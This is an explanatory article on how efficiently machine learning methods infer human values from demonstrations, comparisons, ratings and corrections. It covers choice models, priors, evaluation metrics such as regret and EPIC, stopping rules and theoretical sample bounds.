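# Sample efficiency in learning human values from observations: measurement and comparison

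## How values are learned from observations

Value learning is the part of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from evidence such as their choices, actions or the scores they give. Engineers use it when nobody can write down the goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not think they could state the right trade-off with any confidence. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Collecting the evidence still takes resources, mostly people's time, so researchers judge a method partly by its sample efficiency, which is how few observations it needs to estimate the person's values accurately enough to use.

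Learning from observations produces a value model, a function that estimates how much a person values different outcomes or actions and scores them accordingly. Each observation is one piece of evidence for those estimates. Engineers call the function a reward model when they use its scores to train a second system, but most technical papers use "reward" in both cases.

### Learning a goal instead of copying behaviour

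A program can also learn from a person without modelling their values. In behaviour cloning, it fits a rule that maps situations directly to actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of learning to turn right at a particular intersection. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addressed, instead infers a value model that would explain the person's behaviour.

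*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a value model can in principle carry over to new conditions, while a cloned rule is tied to its training conditions. Highway traffic, for example, differs on every trip, so a car that replayed the expert's path would soon crash.

Learning a value model can also take less evidence than copying an expert's actions. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, only a few of which carried any reward. One program copied the expert's action in every cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. Another learned one weight per region. The second came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first needed. It probably needed fewer largely because it had to learn only 64 weights, rather than an action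 for each of 16,384 cells. It also started with the map of regions and the rules of movement, which helped.

None of this guarantees that the learned values are right. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a value model transfers only if it has captured a stable preference rather than a peculiarity of one city's congestion or sensors. A more basic problem is that many value models fit the same behaviour. For example, a model that scores every action equally is consistent with anything a person does. And if no pedestrian appears during a driving demonstration, the recording holds no evidence of how much room the driver would have left for one.

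### Four kinds of observation

Suppose a household robot has to carry a mug of coffee to a table where its owner sits with a laptop. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) both studied versions of this task. The owner wants the mug kept upright, low over the table, and away from the laptop and herself. The robot doesn't initially know how much each of these matters to her.

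She might give a demonstration by guiding the arm by hand along the path she wants. This provides a whole path at once, but she has to manage every aspect of the task at the same time, which people rarely do. Merker and colleagues point out that someone may steer carefully around the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to her own body.

Or the robot could show her two paths and ask which she prefers. This is a pairwise comparison, and because the learner asks for it, it is also a query. She needs no skill at moving robot arms to answer. But Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that each answer carries little information.

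To give a rating, a person judges one path by itself, for example with a thumbs up or six out of ten. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that such judgements have no built-in reference point, so the rater has to keep them consistent. People also tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a thumbs up for a robot that spilled coffee twice yesterday may only mean that it did better today.

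The last kind is a correction. The owner pushes the robot's arm down towards the table midway through the carry. Conventional robot controllers treat a push as a disturbance and return to the planned path once she lets go. Losey and colleagues treat it as evidence that the plan was wrong, and revise the value model before the robot finishes the task. The revised model can also affect later movements, so that a robot pushed closer to one table will also pass closer to a second.

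People also leave less deliberate evidence of their values. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes switching a robot off in a panic, and even a neat row of shoes by the door, since somebody took the trouble to line them up.

### Values as a weighted sum of features

To learn from any of this, a program needs a form for the value model. The simplest common choice is a list of features, meaning measurable aspects of an outcome, with a weight on each. The value of a path is the weighted sum:

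V(path) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … 

The features are facts about the path that anyone can observe. The weights represent the person's values, which the program has to learn. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each feature ranges from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Owner's weight | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Close to the table | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
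| Away from the laptop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Away from the owner | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Total value** | | **6.1** | **5.1** |

Weights of this kind can be quite easy to interpret. Abbeel and Ng drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of several styles and used their algorithm to fit weights to each style. Careful driving produced a weight of −0.077 on collisions and +0.032 on the right-hand lane. When the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. However, their method guarantees only performance close to the expert's, so sensible-looking weights are encouraging but don't prove that the algorithm recovered the expert's true weights.

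A weighted sum can only express preferences about the features on its list. With enough features it can represent almost any preference, but each feature adds a weight to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) replaced the hand-written list with a neural network that computes the value directly from what the system observed. Both approaches use the same model of how people choose.

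### Noisy choices

The owner values path A at 6.1 and path B at 5.1, but she will not pick A every time. She may glance away, or misjudge a distance. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference in value:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))

The noise parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. The options differ in value by 1.0, so with β = 1 she picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With β = 3 she picks A about 95% of the time, and with β = 0 she picks each option half the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' scores is used to predict who wins.

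The formula depends only on differences between paths, so adding ten points to every path changes no predictions. Doubling all the weights and halving β also leaves every prediction unchanged. Choices therefore cannot determine the overall scale of the weights, and researchers set it by convention. Merker and colleagues, for instance, cap the length of the weight vector at 1.

The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is far better. But real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With that assumption, the 95% above falls to about 91%, and no prediction can exceed 95%.

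The same idea covers demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the paths the person could have taken, with better paths exponentially more likely:

P(path) = exp(β × V(path)) / sum of exp(β × V(other)) over every possible path, including this one

Researchers call this noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, choice. With two paths, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. If a third path C has a value of 4.1 and β stays at 1, the owner demonstrates A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. A real arm can take many more paths, so one demonstration is evidence against many rejected ones. But nobody showed the owner those paths, so the learner has to assume which ones she was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues caution that a wrong assumption can make the inference worse.

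Ratings and corrections fit as well, with some interpretation. A thumbs up becomes a choice of the robot's path over the one the person expected. For corrections, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use a comparison in which the corrected path beats the original. If β is very large, so that people hardly ever err, every observation turns into one or more inequalities on the weights. Choosing A over B gives

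0.2 × w(upright) − 0.5 × w(table) + 0.3 × w(laptop) + 0.1 × w(owner) ≥ 0

This makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. Many weights remain possible. Someone who cares only about the laptop would also have chosen A, as would someone who cares only about spills. To tell these two people apart, the robot needs another query, one where the more upright path passes closer to the laptop.

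### Fitting the model, and what a prior does

Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Programs do this by adjusting the weights to minimise the total penalty over all observations. The penalty for each observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. For example, when the model gives A a probability of 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the owner picks A and 1.31 if she picks B.

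With very few observations this breaks down. After a single answer there is no best fit, because larger weights in the right direction always make that answer look more probable. Something has to hold the estimate in place, and in Bayesian methods that is the prior: what the learner assumes about the person before seeing any observation of them. Each observation then updates the prior by a simple rule:

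probability of the weights after the choice ∝ probability of the choice under those weights × prior probability of the weights

Suppose a robot considers only two kinds of owner. The first has the weights listed in the table and picks A with probability 73%. The second mostly wants the cup low, with a weight of 4 on closeness to the table and 1 on everything else, and picks A only 20% of the time. The owner picks A. If the robot began with even odds, it now gives the first kind a probability of 79%. If it began by giving the first kind 10%, the same answer raises that only to 29%, and the robot would need two more equally strong answers to pass 79%. A poor prior therefore increases the number of observations needed. If the prior were zero, no number of answers would raise it.

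In the method of Losey and colleagues the prior acts as a brake on corrections. Each push changes the weights by

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the robot's path)

where α is the spread of the prior around the robot's initial estimate. Say the owner's push raises closeness to the table from 0.4 to 0.7 but also tips the mug, so that uprightness drops from 0.9 to 0.8. With α = 1 the table weight rises by 0.3 and the weight on uprightness falls by 0.1, which she never intended. A tighter prior, α = 0.1, shrinks both changes tenfold, the wanted one along with the accident. Losey and colleagues' remedy was a second rule that updates only the feature she most likely meant to change. It works by assuming that each push has one purpose, which is itself a guess about people.

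Merker and colleagues tested how much a better prior improves learning. Their simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two features. The standard approach builds its starting estimate from everything in those demonstrations, including the errors, and then uses its first queries to correct them. Their alternative keeps the estimate for features the teacher handled well, uses an uninformative prior for the neglected ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, near zero. Averaged over 20 set-ups, the paths it ranked highest scored 13.0% better on the teacher's true values after five queries, and 11.3% better after ten. The advantage depends on correctly identifying which features the teacher neglected. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes learning a prior from earlier users' complete preference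 profiles, then applying it to a new user without further training.

### What sample efficiency means and why it matters

A method is sample-efficient if it needs few observations to reach a stated level of accuracy. A count of twenty comparisons means little without the model's accuracy after them, and the ranking of two methods can change along the learning curve, the plot of error or performance against observations. The count includes only evidence from the person, so a robot's practice in simulation between questions does not make it less sample-efficient. Theorists use the related term sample complexity, which for Abbeel and Ng is the number of demonstrations that guarantees performance close to the expert's.

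The most obvious reason sample efficiency matters is that observations take people's time. Christiano and colleagues collected several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task from paid contractors, who typically took three to five seconds per answer, so each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human work. Scoring all of the systems' experience would have required a person to watch for hundreds or thousands of hours. Effort also depends on the kind of observation. Merker and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire and found an average physical demand of 3.8 among people who answered queries, compared with 31.7 in a separate group who guided a robot arm by hand. Each group had only 12 people, and the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

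Some queries are dangerous. To learn how much its owner minds hot coffee near her face, a robot might have to move hot coffee near her face. Merker and colleagues displayed their query paths in simulation because running arbitrary paths on a real arm is unsafe. A safety filter would have blocked the bad paths, but a model trained without examples of bad behaviour tends to score it too highly.

People also differ from one another, so learning their values takes more observations. If one user prefers formal answers from a chatbot and another prefers casual ones, a single shared model averages the two and satisfies neither, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead gives each type of person their own weights and infers them from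 a small number of choices. *P-GenRM* (2026), which presents a personalised reward model for language models, reports 59.8% accuracy with one recorded preference per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Losey and colleagues remark that what somebody wants can change from task to task and from day to day, so even a model of one person may not stay accurate.

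## Counting observations and deciding when there are enough

Researchers differ in what they count as one observation and in how they measure a value model's accuracy, so two methods that are each reported to need twenty observations can require very different amounts of work.

### Units of evidence and cost

The most common unit is the label, which is one answer to a comparison or one rating. Demonstrations are harder to count because they vary in size, and ten short ones may contain less evidence than one long one. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) count one action in one situation as a demonstration in their grid and driving tasks, but a whole flight as a demonstration in their lunar-landing task.

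Researchers can compare different kinds of observation by how much human time each takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors made about 15 comparisons a minute. At that pace, a one-minute demonstration is worth the time only if the model learns at least as much from it as from 15 comparisons.

Bits measure how much a learner learns from an answer. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and only if the learner had no idea what the answer would be. Noise reduces this amount. Suppose a robot starts with even odds on which of two paths its owner values more. If she picks the better path 73% of the time, her answer gives the robot 0.16 bits. If she picks it 95% of the time, her answer gives it 0.71 bits, more than four times as much. But a learner can also gain bits that don't change its behaviour, such as bits about the exact weight of an object that never comes near the path.

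The learner's own mistakes can also do harm. Wynn and colleagues, for example, counted the harmful actions a system took while it was still learning.

### Yardsticks for the model

Preference error is the share of new pairs on which the model predicts the wrong choice. Most papers report the complement, accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half right, so a model that scores every option equally gets 50%, the same as guessing. Measuring preference error requires only some answers held back from training, so it is practical with real people. However, even a model with exactly the owner's weights can't reach zero error if her choices vary. If she picks the better of two paths 73% of the time, the model still mispredicts 27% of her answers to that question.

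When the true weights are known, as they are with a simulated teacher, researchers can compare them with the learned weights directly. The usual measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

alignment = (w_learned · w_true) / (‖w_learned‖ × ‖w_true‖)

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. It ignores their overall scale, which choices cannot determine anyway.

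Regret is the value lost by acting on the learned model instead of the true one. Take the three paths for carrying the mug, which the owner values at 6.1, 5.1 and 4.1, and suppose the robot picks the middle one. The absolute regret is 1.0. Relative regret divides that by the best achievable value and comes to 16%. Trinh and colleagues instead use a normalised regret:

normalised regret = (best value − value achieved) / (best value − value of acting at random)

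Choosing among the three paths at random yields 5.1 on average, so the robot did no better than chance and its normalised regret is 100%. Adding ten points to every path would change none of the owner's choices, but it would shrink the relative regret to 6% while leaving the normalised regret at 100%. A claim of "16% regret" is therefore hard to interpret unless the denominator is given.

### Distances between value models

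Alignment applies only to weighted sums of the same features. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between any two value models. It has to ignore differences that cannot affect the best behaviour, including scale and shaping. Shaping adds points for moving closer to the table, for example, and subtracts them for moving away. These points cancel out along the path, so the best path stays the same.

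EPIC first removes any shaping from both models. It then scores a shared collection of movements with each model and computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent models have a distance of 0, models with uncorrelated scores about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If a robot acts optimally on model B when model A is the true one, its regret is at most

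16 × K × ‖A‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, ‖A‖ is the overall size of A's rewards, and K grows when the shared collection under-represents movements the robot will make. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600 before multiplying by K and ‖A‖. The bound is useful mainly because it goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments where nobody has tested the robot.

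Experiments by Gleave and colleagues show how much a model's measured distance from the true rewards depends on the movements used to calculate it. In a simulated maze, a model learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.069, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on it scored −5.57, close to the −5.19 from training on the true rewards. They also built a model called Mirage, which matches the true rewards except at one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random movements rarely reach that spot, and when they used only random movements, Mirage's distance was 0.017, lower than that of the model learned from comparisons, even though a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Mixing in an expert's movements, which lead around the wall, raised Mirage's distance to 0.397.

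Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that the EPIC bound covers only optimal policies, while real training often stops short of one. They show that EPIC does not bound the worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, and they propose a family of distances that bounds this regret from above and below. These distances depend on how actions change the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also uses this information, because EPIC may score physically impossible movements. EPIC omits this information by design so that its result can carry over to a new environment. Gleave co-wrote both the EPIC and STARC papers, so STARC partly corrects his own earlier work.

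All of these distances need a true value model to compare against. Outside simulation, the closest substitute Gleave and colleagues suggest is a model trained on much more human data.

### When the yardsticks disagree

Suppose a robot can choose from ten paths, which form 45 pairs. One value model ranks nine paths correctly but puts the worst path on top. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, so its preference error is only 20%, but a robot using it takes the worst path every time. Another model puts the best path on top and the other nine in reverse order. Its preference error is 80%, but its regret is zero unless something blocks the best path, in which case the robot takes the worst one.

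Wilde and Alonso-Mora's *Do we use the Right Measure?* (2023) gives a similar example for alignment. A robot drives at constant speed along smooth curves, and its user cares equally about route length and discomfort, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration. Two estimates of the user's weights are off by the same amount in opposite directions. The values below are negative because the user wants less of both features.

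| Weights (short route, comfort) | Alignment | Value to the user, destination 1 | Value to the user, destination 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Comfort-leaning: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Speed-leaning: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The two estimates score equally well on alignment. On the way to destination 1, regret is 0.08 for the comfort-leaning weights and 0.52 for the speed-leaning weights. On the way to destination 2, regret is 0.17 for the comfort-leaning weights and zero for the speed-leaning weights. So the alignment scores don't show a real difference between the estimates, and ranking them by regret at one destination gives the wrong ranking for the other.

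This happens because the best path does not change smoothly with the weights. When a robot plans around an obstacle, many different weights lead to the same detour, until a slightly higher weight on short routes sends it around the other side. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that neither kind of measure gives a worst-case guarantee. For any alignment below 1, there is no limit on the value a robot can lose, and near-perfect performance on a training task guarantees nothing about performance on a test task.

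They also measured how often this matters, using random weights in three simulated tasks. The average correlation between alignment and value achieved was between 0.41 and 0.45. The average correlation between the values achieved on two versions of the same task was 0.44 for the curve-driving robot, 0.48 for a highway simulator and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. But they ran no learning algorithm and treated each random set of weights as a possible estimate. A working learner's estimates would cluster near the true weights, where the correlations could differ. Their main practical suggestion, to measure regret on several test tasks instead of one, holds even if they do.

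Preference error is also an imperfect predictor of results in language models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels, then treated each model in turn as the true values. They used the other models to improve a chatbot and measured what share of the possible improvement it achieved. When the chatbot only picked the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share. With full reinforcement learning, which pushes harder towards high scores, the correlation was 0.61. Models of similar accuracy produced quite different results.

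How well accuracy predicts performance also depends on the test questions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict performance at picking the best answer, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the reward model and the chatbot were trained from the same base model. The link is weaker for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 between its own rankings and performance in these two uses, compared with 0.09 and 0.03 for a rival benchmark. A method that reaches 70% accuracy with fewer labels therefore does not necessarily produce a better assistant sooner.

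### Three readings of one learning curve

Once researchers have chosen what counts as one observation and how to measure error, they can plot a learning curve, which shows error against the number of observations. They average the curve over many runs because a single run may be lucky. Three measures are commonly used to summarize the curve as a single number. Queries to threshold is the number of observations after which the error first falls below a chosen level. Performance at a fixed budget is the error after a chosen number of observations. The area under the curve averages the error over the whole range.

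The following example is invented. Two methods have these errors after n observations:

method A: 0.10 + 0.40 × exp(−n/20)

method B: 0.02 + 0.48 × exp(−n/100)

Methods A and B both start with an error of 50%. Method A learns quickly but never gets below 10%, perhaps because it assumes a simple form for the person's values. Method B learns slowly and levels off at 2%.

| Reading | Method A | Method B |
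|---|---|---|
| Observations to reach 20% error | 28 | 99 |
| Observations to reach 5% error | never | 278 |
| Error after 50 observations | 13.3% | 31.1% |
| Error after 300 observations | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| Average error over the first 300 | 12.7% | 17.2% |
| Average error over the first 1,000 | 10.8% | 6.8% |

The curves cross at about 180 observations. A still has the lower average error over the first 300, although by then B's error is less than half of A's, and A's average stays lower until the range extends to nearly 500. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, point out that the area under the curve makes the "curious assumption" that all sample sizes are equally likely. An average over 1,000 observations doesn't help someone who can ask a user only ten questions.

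The data-efficiency gain is the ratio of the numbers of observations that two methods need to reach the same performance. At 20% error, A's gain over B is 99/28, or about 3.5. The gain is 3.9 at 30% error and 2.0 at 10.5%. Below 10% there is no ratio, because A never reaches that error. So a single reported figure, such as Google DeepMind's tenfold gain for language models, applies to one particular level of performance.

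Papers compute the gain in different ways. *Support Vector Machine Active Learning Algorithms with Query-by-Committee versus Closest-to-Hyperplane Selection* (2018) divides the new method's count by the baseline's, so smaller numbers are better. It sets the target at the baseline's average performance over its last 100 training examples. With a budget of 300, this puts the target near the end of the curve, so B would come out ahead whichever of the two invented methods served as the baseline. *Smooth Sailing* (2022) instead reports how many extra labels random selection would need to reach the same performance. At 20% error, that would be 71 labels.

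Real learning curves do not always follow these formulas. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured the curves of 24 classification methods on 265 datasets. In about 14% of the curves, either the error rose significantly at some point as data was added or the improvement came in a late jump. The share was 27.9% for a small neural network and 5.3% for logistic regression, the calculation that fits a weighted-sum value model to Bradley-Terry choices. The datasets did not involve human values, so the exact shares may not carry over. But an error that falls below a threshold can rise above it again, so a careful study checks that it stays below it.

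### Stopping when regret is probably low

Reading a threshold off a curve requires knowing the error, and with a real person nobody knows it. Trinh and colleagues worked out how a robot can estimate its own regret and stop asking for demonstrations once it is confident that the regret is low. A person chooses an acceptable regret ε, say 0.3, and a confidence level α, usually 95%. The demonstrations suffice when

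P(normalised regret ≤ ε, given the demonstrations) ≥ α

After each demonstration, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It updates its probabilities over possible weights and draws a large sample of weights from them.
2. It finds the most probable weights and works out the best policy for them.
3. For every set of weights in the sample, it computes how much normalised regret that policy would have if those weights were the true ones.
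4. It sorts these regrets from smallest to largest and reads off a value near the 95th percentile.
5. If that value is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it requests another demonstration.

Step 4 includes a safety margin because a sample only approximates the probabilities. With 1,000 sampled weights, the robot uses the 961st regret in the sorted list instead of the 950th, to be 95% confident that the bound is not too low.

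The robot can pass the test without knowing the weights precisely. If two very different sets of weights lead to the same actions, the regret is low under both and the robot can stop. Repeated demonstrations of the same point leave the regret high under some plausible weights, so the robot keeps collecting demonstrations.

Trinh and colleagues compared the Bayesian test with two simpler rules. The convergence rule stops when the policy has not changed for a few demonstrations in a row. It often stopped too soon, since a run of similar demonstrations also leaves the policy unchanged. The validation rule holds back one of every few demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces all those held back. It was about as accurate as the Bayesian test at detecting when there were enough demonstrations, and the difference was not significant. In the grid and driving tasks, however, the Bayesian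 test needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations. Letting the robot choose where to receive the next demonstration saved about another 13%.

Earlier guarantees were far looser. Trinh and colleagues calculate that Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations to guarantee a normalised regret of 0.1 with 95% confidence. In a grid of 25 cells, the Bayesian bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

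Eleven people then taught the robot through an online interface. In the grid task, it stopped after seeing actions for 22% of the cells, compared with 45% under the convergence rule and 64% under the validation rule. People also rated the resulting behaviour slightly higher, but the difference was not significant with so few participants. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teacher, which picked situations at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative situations.

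The 95% figure holds only if the robot uses the same features as the teacher and has a reasonable model of the teacher's mistakes. In a small simulated test, the robot's judgements stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the rate at which it wrongly declared that it had enough demonstrations passed 5% when around 20% were suboptimal. A missing feature is a bigger problem. If the robot has no feature for closeness to the laptop, none of its sampled weights can reflect the regret of passing too near it, so the robot may confidently stop too early.

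### Testing a finished model

Checking whether a robot already has the right values can take far fewer questions than teaching it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a check to a driving test. Their standard for passing is that, from every starting situation s, the robot's behaviour loses at most ε by the human's values:

V_best(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε

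The aim is to find the smallest set of questions that keeps the chances of passing a misaligned robot and of failing an aligned one below chosen limits.

Each preference that follows from the human's values rules out some of the possible weights, but most are redundant because other preferences rule out the same weights. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove the redundant preferences and turn the rest into questions. In one grid world, the goal is worth +50, each cell of land −1 and each cell of water −50. Two questions are enough to certify any robot: whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

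This works because Brown and colleagues assume that the robot's answers reflect the values it acts on, and they call such a robot rational. They also assume that its values are a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, an exact guarantee is impossible, because the robot might act differently in the same situation next time.

When people cannot write down their own values, someone has to learn those values before building the test. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues collected up to 100 preferences from a simulated human and distilled them into tests, one of which classified every robot correctly with six questions. The robot answers only those six questions, but the simulated human had already answered 100. Reusing the test on many robots saves effort, but it does not reduce what the first person has to teach. A pilot study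 with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate, so human inconsistency probably lowers accuracy considerably.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can be enough to test a robot across an unlimited number of environments with the same states and values. But the tester must be able to build any environment and see the robot's entire policy in it, so this is not yet a practical test.

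### Sample sizes in choice surveys

Economists and health researchers have long estimated values from choices, in surveys called discrete choice experiments. Each respondent answers a series of questions that offer options with different attributes, such as price or waiting time. Survey designers usually fix the number of respondents in advance, often with a rule of thumb by Johnson and Orme:

N > 500 × c / (t × a)

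Here c is the largest number of levels that any attribute has, t is the number of questions per person, and a is the number of options per question. *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch*, a survey of women in India and Nigeria, had at most three levels per attribute, ten questions and two options:

N > 500 × 3 / (10 × 2) = 75

The 500 is the number of times each of the three levels appears in a balanced design, since 75 people answering ten two-option questions see 1,500 options in total. Orme meant the rule as a minimum and advised recruiting at least twice as many people, which here means at least 150. The researchers recruited 125 women for each group in India. *Preferences for community-based asynchronous-review eye clinics in the UK* likewise raised a minimum of 78 people per group to a target of 100.

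The rule doesn't account for target accuracy or how noisy the answers are, so a survey on a familiar purchase and one on a confusing medical choice get the same N if their layouts match. *Medical Brain Drain*, a survey of 527 Italian medical students, explains that researchers accept this because a formal calculation would require the preferences and the noise level, which the survey is meant to find out. The Bayesian stopping test avoids this problem by recalculating after every observation.

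Survey samples are designed to estimate the average preferences of a group. Seventy-five respondents who make ten choices each provide 750 choices in total, but ten may be too few for a good model of any one person's values.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Differences in set-up can easily make one learning method look two or three times as data-efficient as another, so a comparison should hold at least the following fixed.

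- **Query pool.** Both methods should choose from the same possible questions. If most pairs in the pool have an obvious answer, a method that searches for informative pairs will beat random choice by a wide margin, and a better pool would shrink the gap. The pairs used to measure preference error should be the same for both methods and separate from the pool.
- **Starting data.** *Learning active learning at the crossroads?* (2020) gave every method identical initial examples, stopped each one at 250 labels, and repeated the process from five different starts on each of five splits of the data. A method that begins with ten demonstrations has already used ten observations, and the count should include them.
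- **Tuning effort.** Most methods have settings that somebody has to adjust, and Viering and Loog note that the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data. Settings tuned once at 1,000 observations will make a method look worse at 20. Tuning also consumes labels. A method with 20 labels for training and 1,000 for choosing its settings has used 1,020.
- **Number of teachers.** Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that the relation between weights and performance varied drastically from one simulated user to the next. Both methods should face the same set of teachers, with the same noise, and the results should show the spread across teachers as well as the average. A thousand answers from one person are no substitute for a hundred from each of ten.
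- **Runs that never reach the threshold.** Suppose seven of ten runs reach the target after 30 queries and three have not reached it when the budget runs out at 100. Averaging only the successes gives 30. Counting each failure as 100 gives 51, which is still too low, because those runs would have needed more than 100 queries if they ever succeeded. *Semi-Supervised Active Learning for Support Vector Machines* (2016) reports such runs explicitly. Here that would mean stating that 70% of runs succeeded within the budget and that the median was 30 queries.

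## Mathematical bounds on the number of observations

A learning curve describes only the tasks and teachers tested. Theorists try to cover every task of a given kind by proving that a certain number of observations is enough, or that every method needs at least a certain number.

### What a guarantee promises

Most of these results guarantee that, after a certain number of observations, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the allowed probability of a larger one, which even a good method can produce if the observations happen to be unrepresentative.

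Suppose a robot keeps asking its owner the same question, path A or path B, to estimate how often she picks A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that n answers are enough if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A sample of 185 answers is enough to estimate the true share to within 0.1 with probability 95%. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 raises this number to 738, while cutting δ tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, raises it only to 300. Most of the bounds below also grow much faster when the tolerance shrinks than when δ does.

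The figure of 185 is an upper bound on the number of answers the robot needs, whatever the owner's habits are. If she picks each path half the time, which is the hardest case, about 96 answers are enough. If she picks A 98% of the time, a single answer will probably be enough. It has a 98% chance of being A, which would give an estimate of 100%, close enough to the true rate. The robot doesn't know in advance how often she picks each path, so the guarantee has to cover the hardest case.

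A lower bound is a proof that no method can succeed on every task of a given kind with fewer than a certain number of observations. One hard task is enough to prove a lower bound, so most tasks of that kind may still need fewer observations. Theorists often state both kinds of bound as an "order", which drops constant multipliers and so shows how fast the number of observations grows but not how large it is.

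### How many demonstrations match an expert

Abbeel and Ng proved an upper bound on the number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn from an expert. Their robot adds up each feature over a demonstration, with later steps counting for less, and averages the totals over all the demonstrations. Since the value of a path is a weighted sum of features, a robot whose own behaviour produces the same averages does as well as the expert whatever the weights are, so it never has to find the true weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still presents the method as matching features instead of recovering values.

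The robot's loss compared with the expert is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features. The discount γ sets how far ahead rewards matter: roughly 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so no single step is worth more than 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

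| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features | 1.2 million | 120 million |
| 1,000 features | 212 million | 21 billion |

At one minute each, even 1.2 million demonstrations would take a person 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

The number of features, k, appears twice in the formula. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average for one feature is off by a given amount. Adding up this chance over all k features puts k inside the logarithm, where it has little effect. Abbeel and Ng then combine the errors into a single distance, allowing for every feature to be off by the maximum at once. This also puts k in front of the logarithm, where it has a much larger effect.

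Part of the growth with γ arises because the tolerance of 0.1 is an absolute amount, while the largest possible total reward, 1/(1 − γ), rises from 10 when γ is 0.9 to 100 when γ is 0.99. The 21 billion demonstrations therefore guarantee a loss of at most 0.1% of that maximum. If the tolerance is instead set at 10% of the maximum, the formula no longer depends on γ, and the numbers fall to about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 2.1 million for 1,000.

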